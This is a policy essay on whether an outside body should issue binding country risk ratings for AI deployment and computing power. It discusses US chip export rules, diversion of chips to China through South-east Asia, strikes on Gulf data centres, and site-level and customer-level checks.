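# Binding Country Risk Ratings for AI Deployment and Computing Power

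## What a binding country rating for AI would be

A country risk rating is a published judgement that places a whole country in a risk class for a stated purpose. Banks have long rated countries for money-laundering risk, and governments group countries before they license exports of sensitive technology. A binding country risk rating for AI would go further than either. An outside body would issue it, and it would limit where companies may offer AI models and where they may buy or place compute (the chips and data centres that train and run those models). As of December 2026, no accredited body issues binding AI ratings of countries, but the idea became more concrete in November 2026, when the United States named five countries as too likely to leak advanced chips to China.

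Suppose a European cloud company wants a data centre in South-east Asia and has narrowed the choice to Malaysia and the Philippines. Malaysia looks better on ordinary business grounds. In Malay Mail's *Power play* (2026), a regional director at the construction consultancy Turner and Townsend told the news agency AFP that Malaysia's standardised permits and predictable power allocation let developers move faster, while structural barriers slow projects in the Philippines.

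Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has required a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Philippines is not among the five. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so an American rival could build on the next plot in Johor without the licence that the European company needs. Within about a week, Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

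That is already a binding classification of countries, but one government drew it up for its own security. Suppose instead that an outside body rated countries and put one of the company's two candidates in its worst class for diversion (the passing of controlled chips or computing power to a user whom the law bars from having them). If the rating is only advice, the company can weigh it against the price of land and electricity, and may decide that cheap power matters more. If the rating binds, the company loses that choice. An exporting state might refuse licences for the worst class, or a bank might have made its loan conditional on the country's class. A data centre also needs new chips every few years, so a worse rating in year four could leave the company unable to replace its old ones.

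### Third-party, accredited, binding

The definition includes the words "for a stated purpose" because a country may deserve different ratings for different purposes. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, sort countries by their strength in the AI supply chain and name Singapore as a leader in human and institutional capacity. BIS names Singapore as an unacceptable diversion risk. Both could be right, since a country can have capable institutions and also be a trading hub through which goods easily pass to other countries. A single "AI risk" class for Singapore would have to average the two judgements, and the average would probably be of little use to anyone.

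ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard on testing, inspection and certification, provides the standard vocabulary for outside checking. An assessment is first-party if the provider of what is being assessed carries it out, second-party if someone with a user interest does, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. By these definitions, a government's report on itself is first-party. The American list is probably second-party, because ISO/IEC count regulators who protect the public among the users, and BIS acts for a state with an interest in where the chips go. A consultancy that rated countries under the control of BIS would still be doing second-party work, and one that Malaysia paid and directed to rate Malaysia would be doing first-party work.

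A third-party body here means an assessor that is neither the rated country nor a buyer, seller or government that uses the rating. Few candidates fully meet this definition. A body that a dozen chip-exporting states fund and govern represents their collective interest as users of the rating. A body in which every rated state has a vote starts to resemble self-assessment.

An accredited body is an assessor whose competence and independence a recognised authority has checked. EU law defines accreditation as an attestation by a national accreditation body (EUR-Lex, 2021). Each member state has one such body, which acts as a public authority and does not compete with its counterparts, according to *The European System of Accreditation* by LASA, Lithuania's accreditation body. Accreditation vouches for the assessor but does not establish that any particular rating is correct. It also fits awkwardly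 when the assessor rates countries, because a national accreditation body would be vouching for a rater that might later grade that body's own government. However, ISO/IEC allow an accreditation body to draw its authority from elsewhere, including contracts or market acceptance.

A binding rating is one that changes what its users are allowed to do under a law, treaty or contract. A legislature, a group of treaty states or two contracting parties must give the rating this force, since it has none of its own. ISO/IEC note that even a formal statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Those who make the rating binding also decide whether it binds companies, lenders or licensing officers. The rated country has no obligation to the rating body, but it is affected by what others stop doing because of the rating.

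### Sanctions, indexes, certificates and credit ratings

A sanction is a government's ban on certain dealings, imposed as an act of foreign policy. The government need not claim to have measured anything, and companies must obey regardless of their own view of the risk. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks that publishes guidance on financial crime, therefore covers sanctions in separate questions from the other factors in a bank's country ratings.

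An index scores countries so that readers can compare them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) covers 135 countries and lowers the final score of any country whose government has deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democratic processes. It found documented cases in 35 countries. One deployment multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90, so a country on 50 points with four such deployments drops to 45. That may be a sensible weight for comparing national performance, but a company deciding whether to sell surveillance tools to that government might base its decision on those deployments alone, and a five-point loss would hide them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, and warns readers not to treat the result as a judgement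 or ranking.

A firm's certificate covers one organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a programme to accredit the auditors of leading AI companies. It addresses the same worry about unqualified assessors, but its auditors would examine a company that can open its files and change its own practices within months. A country rating covers laws, customs services and regulators, along with every firm that operates under them, good or bad.

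A sovereign credit rating is an opinion on whether a government will repay its debts. It does not measure whether the state controls the chips passing through its ports. The credit-rating company S&P Global separates credit ratings from its analysis of computing risk in its publications. Its report *Compute sovereignty* treats jurisdiction (a territory with its own laws and regulators, usually a state) as a source of risk for computing infrastructure, and opens with a notice that the report is not a rating action.

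The closest product on the market is probably the commercial country risk ranking. LSEG's *Why do you need Country Risk Ranking?* advertises information on more than 240 countries and territories, divided into criminal, economic and political factors, to help customers make decisions. Customers are free to ignore the ranking, and it is not about AI.

### Two decisions

A rating could guide decisions about deployment or about compute, which need different evidence. Deployment decisions cover whether a developer offers its model to people in a country, sells it to the government there, or lets a local partner run a copy. The developer wants to know what users and officials will do with the model, and whether a local court or regulator would notice harm and act on it. Compute decisions cover renting capacity in a foreign data centre or building one. The chip seller wants to know whether the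 servers will still be in the data centre next year, and who is logging in to them.

American policy has sometimes treated chips and model weights together and sometimes separately. In January 2025 BIS sorted countries into three tiers that determined their access to advanced chips and to the closed weights of the most capable models (weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the scheme, which put 18 countries in the top tier. BIS did little to implement it and stopped enforcing it that May. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights but added licence requirements for chips by destination, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

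Remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country, makes it harder to decide which country a rating should describe. A data centre in Johor can run a model for users in Brazil on behalf of a company whose parent is in Shanghai. BIS partly avoids this problem with a headquarters test, which classes a company by where it, or its ultimate parent, is based. Suppliers to data centres anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Our European company would face that test in the Philippines too. A country rating for compute would cover the data centre's location but not its customers.

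### Four jobs

Somebody has to set the standard, assess each country against it, accredit the assessor, and enforce the result. One body may do several of these jobs, or different bodies may do them. ISO/IEC allow the owner of an assessment scheme to be the assessor itself, a government authority or a trade association.

The US government does everything except accreditation, which nobody does. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), and BIS administers the licences. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This arrangement is quick, but it leaves a listed country with no separate assessor to persuade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and his co-authors propose a different split, in which a new International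 AI Organization would certify states and the participating states would enforce the certifications through their trade rules.

Separating assessment from enforcement also has drawbacks. If an assessor has no enforcer, governments may act on its ratings only when the ratings suit them. An enforcer that relies on outside ratings also acts on the assessor's mistakes, and may have no way to correct them.

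None of the international AI bodies that exist in 2026 gives countries ratings that carry consequences. According to the World Internet Conference, a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report in July, governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and a network of national institutes runs joint tests of AI systems. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Some of these bodies might one day set standards or accredit assessors.

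### The case for and the main worries

One argument for a shared rating is that a single assessor could establish facts every supplier needs and publish them once. Suppliers to Malaysia, for example, all need to know whether AI servers are controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act. Its trade ministry stated in June 2025 that they were not, according to The Rakyat Post. Much of what a supplier needs would still be missing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that companies may now need to look into their customers' customers, which no country rating can do for them.

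An outside body could also rate countries more consistently. When BIS upgraded the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it cited the country's military partnership with the United States as well as its commitment to preventing diversion. A government may reasonably reward an ally, but a supplier cannot tell how much of such a decision reflects risk. An outside body that kept to published risk criteria would have to leave the alliance out.

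Shared ratings might also reduce duplicated checking. Each bank now builds its own country methodology, and the many exporters, lenders and cloud firms in an AI supply chain could end up doing the same. European accreditation aims to make one certificate enough to prove an assessor's technical capacity. Shared ratings would save work only if users accepted them, and a bank that still fears its own regulator may well repeat the checks.

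The most ambitious argument for a binding rating is that it would push weak regulators to improve. States can gain business by undercutting each other's rules, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sets out the case for international monitoring where they have reason to do so. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, would exclude states without certification from valuable trade, so that lax rules cost them more than they earn. Only around a quarter of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so there is room for improvement. But the pressure works best on governments that could regulate and choose not to. A government that lacks the specialists to regulate would lose trade without becoming better able to do so.

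However, a single rating for a whole country is blunt because it treats all of the country's data centres alike, whoever uses them. Malaysia had signed power agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by June 2026, and about 30 per cent of that was linked to companies based in the United States, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*; who would use the rest was less clear. Exemptions can make the rating less blunt, but each one brings back the company-by-company checking that the rating was meant to avoid.

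Putting a country in the wrong class could also cost it a lot of money before anyone corrected the mistake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The rating body's legitimacy, meaning that those affected have good reason to accept its decisions as authoritative, is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. States that distrust the body could instead build their own supply of computing power. Tanner and colleagues observe that export controls have already pushed governments towards domestic capacity, some of which may end up stranded or underused.

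Risk may also move elsewhere. Analysts at DBS, a Singaporean bank, told clients that the November rule could shift investment towards places with fewer regulatory hurdles. The European company might well pick the Philippines for that reason. But the Philippines' absence from the American list does not mean that anyone has examined its customs service and found it better than Malaysia's.

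## Which AI risks belong to a country and which to an operator, site or customer

If the European cloud company moved its project from Malaysia to the Philippines and kept the same customers, staff and building plans, some of its risks would change because the site would have a different government, customs service and neighbours. The other risks would stay the same. A country rating can only measure the part of a risk that depends on the country, which is large for some AI risks and close to zero for others.

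### Diversion

Trade statistics are probably the best evidence that diversion varies by country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Such gaps can have innocent causes (goods in transit may never enter the transit country's figures), but these seem unlikely to explain all of a $3 billion difference. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Of those three countries, only Malaysia is on the American list. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so a country's absence from its results is weak evidence that no chips are diverted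 through it.

Within countries, a few companies seem to account for most of the diverted computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Part of the estimate rests on a dozen publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to roughly 282,000 units. Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, allegedly diverted 141,000 of these, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed may account for another 111,000, which together make up about nine-tenths of the total. Most of the allegations remain unproved, and large cases attract more investigators, so the two companies' true share is probably smaller. Still, the amount diverted could change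 a great deal if these two companies behaved differently, even if no country changed its laws.

The companies involved are often not in the country named on the shipping papers. In late September 2026, American prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the papers allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore as the buyers. A bad rating for those two countries would have flagged the route but not the seller, which was near Los Angeles. Taiwan, which is not on the American list either, indicted nine people in September over illegal exports of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

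### War and attacks on data centres

At the start of March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike close to a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS groups its data centres into availability zones, which should keep working when a neighbouring zone fails. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS said in September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

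The country clearly affects the risk of attack. Iran aimed at Gulf states that host American bases and sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the Emirates alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. But sites inside the Emirates fared very differently. Work on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre a few kilometres from the danger area, "never stopped", an executive at a state-owned AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*.

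Some of the danger also depends on the operator. In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies that they might attack, including large American technology firms and G42, the Emirates' main AI company. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and funds that give such companies money, land or energy (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). A little-known local operator in Abu Dhabi may therefore be safer than an American one nearby.

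A rating would also have had to change quickly. A consultant on Middle Eastern data centres told EnterpriseAM that at the beginning of 2026 he would have called the region one of the most robust markets, a couple of steps ahead of Europe in growth. A body that reviewed countries once a year would probably have agreed with him in January. In July, four months after the strikes, the United States moved the Emirates into an export group alongside its close allies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). That decision was about who could be trusted with chips, so it does not conflict with the evidence of physical danger.

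Insurers already price the risk of political violence project by project. The French bank Natixis, the main lender to two data centres in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, that serve Google, asked their developer to buy cover against political violence before it would refinance them. That cover now costs several per cent of the insured value, whereas similar premiums were below 1 per cent before the war, according to *Μέση Ανατολή* (2026), an article in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on the Financial Times. Part of the price reflects Saudi Arabia's location, but an insurer can also consider the tenant, the building and the sum at stake, and can change the price at renewal.

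Operators can also reduce the risk without leaving the country. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026) cites six people who say the Emirates are revising their plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus. One option is to spread the data centres across the country. Officials have also suggested building underground and placing drone defences nearby. A country rating would give a dispersed, defended network the same grade as a single large campus.

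### Seizure, weak oversight and misuse by the state

State seizure of data or model weights fits a country rating fairly well, because every data centre in a territory is subject to the same police and courts, and national law limits what they may take. The evidence is mostly laws and policies, though, with few incidents to test them against. The Emirates, for example, generally have strict policies on where domestic companies keep their data, but let some of them move it abroad after the strikes.

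Exposure still varies within a country. A data centre that runs a model must hold a working copy of its weights, while a developer that serves the same users from across the border keeps the weights beyond the reach of local police. The operator's home state also matters, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. States can also agree to exceptions for single sites. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a framework for "digital embassies", through which a government extends its own AI infrastructure into another country under agreed safeguards. Two data centres in the same city could then carry different seizure risks because a treaty covers only one of them.

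AI oversight also varies by country, at least in written law. The EU puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Britain relies on voluntary testing, and the United States revoked its reporting requirement for large training runs in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the three and found that all of them relied on companies' own figures for the compute they used, with no independent technical way to check them. A good rating for a country's rules would therefore not show that a particular company there had reported honestly. It would be more useful to a developer that wants to know whether the country has a regulator that could act on a complaint.

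Misuse against citizens differs from other risks because the state itself may be responsible. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* found documented cases in only about a quarter of the countries it covers, which is decent evidence that the risk varies by country, though it probably understates misuse where journalists and campaigners cannot work freely. Within a country, the risk depends mainly on which agency is buying and what for. A ban on the whole country would deny the model both to an interior ministry that may want to track protesters and to a public hospital that wants to read X-rays. A rating that applied only to sales to police and security agencies would do less harm, although private contractors can buy on an agency's behalf.

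Forced labour or dangerous conditions at the mines and factories that supply AI hardware hardly depend on the country where the data centre stands. According to the World Economic Forum, one Taiwanese company makes more than 90 per cent of advanced graphics processors. Data centres in Malaysia, the Philippines and Germany therefore draw on much the same supply chain. A buyer would need to know about the places where the metals are mined and the servers are assembled, which a rating of the host country does not cover.

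### Four hard cases

An American-run data centre in Malaysia would be in a listed country but benefit from the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned buyers, which treats an American parent as a sign of low diversion risk. That may be reasonable for large cloud companies with valuable reputations. But the two American cases above suggest that an American address is weak evidence by itself, although both involved sellers rather than data-centre operators. American ownership can also increase a site's risk of physical attack, as it did in the Gulf. A single class for Malaysia could not express both effects.

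A Chinese-owned company might use a data centre in a close American ally such as Japan, which would presumably get a good rating. If the company wants to buy advanced chips and keep them in Japan, the seller already needs a licence because of the headquarters test, which has applied in some form since November 2023. BIS restated this in 2026 guidance, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the company rents the chips instead, the new rule applies only above a threshold equal to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both restrictions depend on who owns the customer, so Japan's rating would make no difference.

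Chip rentals make it hard to decide what a country rating should count. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). The chips stayed where they were, so customs records would show nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier rental agreement was in the name of a subsidiary registered in Singapore, so a check on the place of registration would have found a Singaporean customer. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate for that reason. Though legal, the rentals would be relevant to Malaysia's rating if it measures how far Chinese developers can reach American compute, but not if it measures how well Malaysia enforces its own law.

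The last case is a model whose weights anyone can download. A binding rating limits what a supplier may do, and once the weights are published there is no supplier left to limit. People in a badly rated country can download the file from a host elsewhere or get it from someone who already has it. The US control on model weights of January 2025 covered only closed weights, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A country rating could influence the developer only before release. Because weights published in one country are available in all of them, the developer would have to plan for the worst-rated country. A rating could still govern paid services around the model, or sales of the chips that large-scale use requires.

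### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of what a country rating can do about diversion, country A has 100 data centres, of which 8 divert chips, and country B has 100, of which 1 does. An outside body correctly rates A as high risk and B as low risk.

The exporting states could treat A's rating as a ban, or they could screen individual sites with a check that catches 80 per cent of diverters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean sites. In the table, every flagged site loses its chips.

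| Policy | Diverters stopped | Clean sites blocked | Clean sites blocked per diverter stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar country A | 8 | 92 | 11.5 |
| Screen both countries | 7.2 | 19.1 | 2.7 |
| Screen A only | 6.4 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Screen B only | 0.8 | 9.9 | 12.4 |

The ban on A stops the most diverters of the four policies. Compared with screening A alone, it stops 1.6 more diverters but blocks 82.8 more clean sites, or about 52 for each extra diverter. Someone who thinks a single diverting data centre could do enormous harm might accept that. But the ban stops only 0.8 more diverters than screening both countries, so it would lose that advantage if just one of A's eight diverters reopened in B, where nobody is checking.

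The rating works much better as a guide to where to inspect. A flagged site in A has a 41 per cent chance of being a diverter (6.4 out of 15.6 flagged sites), compared with about 7 per cent in B. An agency with a limited number of inspectors should send them to A first and require more evidence before acting on a flag in B. If the body has overrated the danger in A, the inspectors waste some visits, but the clean sites keep their chips.

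The argument depends heavily on the screen catching 80 per cent of diverters. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have uncovered between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion, with a middle value of 25 per cent. Those figures cover detection after the fact, so they are only a rough comparison for a screen before sale. If the screen caught only 25 per cent, screening A would stop 2 diverters, while the ban would stop 8, and the ban would look more attractive. Spending on better screens would then be an alternative to banning countries.

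Two more simplifications make the country rating look better than it is. The example counts sites as if they were all the same size, but in the alleged cases most of the chips went through two companies. If B's one diverter were on that scale, B could easily account for more diverted chips than A. The example also assumes that the rating body knows the true numbers, when in practice it would see only the cases that someone has caught. If A has 4 diverters and finds 2 of them, while B has 8 and finds 1, A looks twice as bad on known cases, even though it has half as many diverters and is better at catching them. Rating countries on prosecutions would therefore give governments a reason to stop prosecuting.

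### Checks on operators, sites, customers and chips

Several kinds of check apply below the country level, mostly to diversion and remote access. A company would learn little from them about the host state's seizure laws or its treatment of citizens, so a country assessment would still be useful for those questions.

Certifying operators means approving a company once for all its data centres, perhaps in several countries. The American rule of July 2026 does something similar inside one country: G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may buy advanced chips for the Emirates without a licence until 6 April 2027. A certifier can demand ownership records, accounts and a history of past deals, which a Singaporean registration does not provide. These would have been useful with Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China,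 according to C4ADS. But an approved operator can change hands or take on new customers the following month. The approval also depends on what the approving state wants from the operator. G42 and Core42 must apply to BIS after April unless they have become American companies, and the rule does not specify what that involves.

Site security standards set requirements for a building, such as guards, access logs and a regular count of the chips. An inspector with a delivery list can find a shortage that no national statistic would reveal. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites came to about 86,000. The gap is not proof of smuggling, as chips may be in storage or on their way, but it gives an investigator something specific to ask about. Inspectors can also check the power supply. American officials say that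 one Thai buyer lacked the data-centre space for the roughly 100 megawatts of servers it had ordered, and that Nvidia should have noticed. In Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Nvidia replies that start-ups use servers to secure finance and data-centre space. This reply has some merit, because a rule that required the building first would shut out many honest newcomers. A site standard cannot reveal who is logging in from abroad. It would not have saved AWS's Bahrain region either, since the damage there was greater than the system's backups could absorb.

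Customer identity checks would have dealt with the rented server more directly. The cloud provider asks who owns the customer, who runs it and what the computing is for, much as a bank does when it opens an account. BIS now expects chip exporters to keep records of these checks by foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and a data centre's refusal to supply the information counts as a warning sign. Ansari rates the checks as feasible in the near term but sees coordination as the main difficulty, because a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several others. Providers would have to share customer information with competitors, which they may not want to do. Ansari cites a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a set limit, without looking at the customer's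 data or code. Identity checks also depend on truthful ownership papers, and they do not show what an approved customer does with the model afterwards.

Chip location verification checks the hardware itself. In one design, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, which are separated by a narrow strait. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, and the owner may have an innocent reason for that.

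The rented server in Malaysia would have passed a location test every day, because it never left the building. More ambitious hardware would count the operations a chip performs, to show whether someone is training a large model. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Power monitoring is available now, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and chip imports. But a power reading on its own cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings raise false alarms.

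## How governments sort countries for AI chips and digital equipment

In under two years the United States has drawn up two country lists for AI chips, and the European Commission has asked for the power to draw up a similar list for digital equipment. The first American list covered the whole world, and BIS abandoned it before anyone had to comply. The second, in force since November 2026, singles out five countries. EU member states removed the proposed European power from the bill in late November because they feared Chinese retaliation.

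### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, sellers needed an American licence to send advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries on older American watch lists, but not elsewhere. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to every destination but exempted buyers the bureau trusted.

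The top tier consisted of 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Several exceptions, described in the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, let sellers ship chips there without applying for a license. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, and sellers could expect to be refused a license to ship there. Nearly all other countries were in the middle tier, including Malaysia, the Philippines, Switzerland and Poland.

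BIS set a cap for each middle-tier country in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000. The cap for 2025 to 2027 was about 790 million TPP per country, or some 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

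Some buyers could avoid the caps. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards them. Large companies from the United States or the top tier could apply to become "universal validated end users", a status that let them build data centres in many countries under a single authorisation. The holders could put no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

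This scheme put Malaysia and the Philippines in the same tier, with the same cap. Our European cloud company would have had to worry about other buyers, because a few big projects in Johor could have used up Malaysia's allowance before the company applied. Its nationality would also have mattered, since a German firm could apply for the universal authorisation but a Polish one could not. A uniform cap limits how many chips can leak through any one country, but this one gave Malaysia, where data centres were multiplying, the same allowance as countries that had hardly any, whether or not anyone there was smuggling chips.

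Nvidia called the rule misguided. The European Commission objected that only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, which would have split the EU's single market for chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, days later. One reason BIS gave was that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Because the rule was not enforced, it is unknown whether the tiers would have reduced smuggling.

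BIS had no replacement ready, and the abandoned rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe this period as uncertain. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 headquarters test still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

In the meantime BIS considered a shorter list. A draft rule of July 2025 would have restricted chips for Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kamel (2025), *US Reportedly Mulling Over AI Chip Export Curbs On Malaysia And Thailand*. That month Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. Anyone sending such chips out of the country must now notify the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead, according to The Japan Times. The United States listed Malaysia anyway, 16 months later. This suggests that one visible reform is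 not enough to keep a country off the list. It does not prove the permits were useless, since they do not address Chinese companies that rent chips inside Malaysia.

### The five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the official text of the November rule. According to its summary, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are listed because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", while the background section calls the risk "unacceptable". A regulator could check the first description against a normal rate of diversion if it published one, but the summary gives no figure. The second depends on how much diversion the United States will tolerate, which no outside assessor could determine by counting chips.

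Trade patterns probably explain why four of the five are in South-east Asia, though not why Brazil is the fifth. In National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a trade lawyer recalls that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in nearby data centres, and operators built more to serve them. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through the region.

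The four countries' laws differ much more than their place on the list suggests. Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its framework, and Indonesia has no dedicated system, according to Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. The list seems to be based on where chips go rather than on the quality of a state's controls, since Singapore and Indonesia would otherwise probably be in different classes.

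BIS can take the differences into account because it reviews licence applications for the five countries case by case. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with it on enforcement, as well as American security and foreign policy. The country's record therefore puts it on the list and can then make a licence easier or harder to get, even for an honest company.

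The table combines the accounts by Steptoe and A&O Shearman of how the rule treats advanced chips.

| Destination | Which sales need a licence | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | All, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the seller files monthly reports | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | All, unless BIS has approved the parties in advance | Presumes approval |
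| Older watch lists (groups D:1 and D:4), except close partners | All | Presumes approval |
| Arms-embargoed countries (group D:5) and Macau | All | Presumes refusal, but reviews some weaker chips for China and Macau case by case |
| Everywhere else | Sales to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau, or to data centres that rent them large amounts of compute | Presumes refusal for most such buyers; case by case for rentals |

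BIS draws up group D:1 for national security reasons and group D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. On paper, a buyer in one of those countries now has an easier application than a buyer in Singapore. That may be sensible if few chips leak through those countries, but it means the table does not rank governments by how much the United States trusts them.

In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates from D:4 to A:5, a group of close allies, to give the country "enhanced favorable treatment". Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept one specifically for the Emirates. Companies without advance approval still have to apply for a licence, though BIS expects to grant it.

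The November rule on chip design sorts countries in another way. It makes it harder for foreign factories to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the chip's designer. One of the two kinds of recognition is open only to designers based in Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. Israel, unlike Singapore, is not on the diversion list. The two lists address different concerns, but a company that works in both countries needs a lawyer to tell it which list applies to which transaction.

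### How a country could leave the list

Adding a country is easy because the Commerce Secretary need only consult one other senior official. The rule's summary also warns unlisted governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Commerce may also put companies on the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence. Import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to AI.

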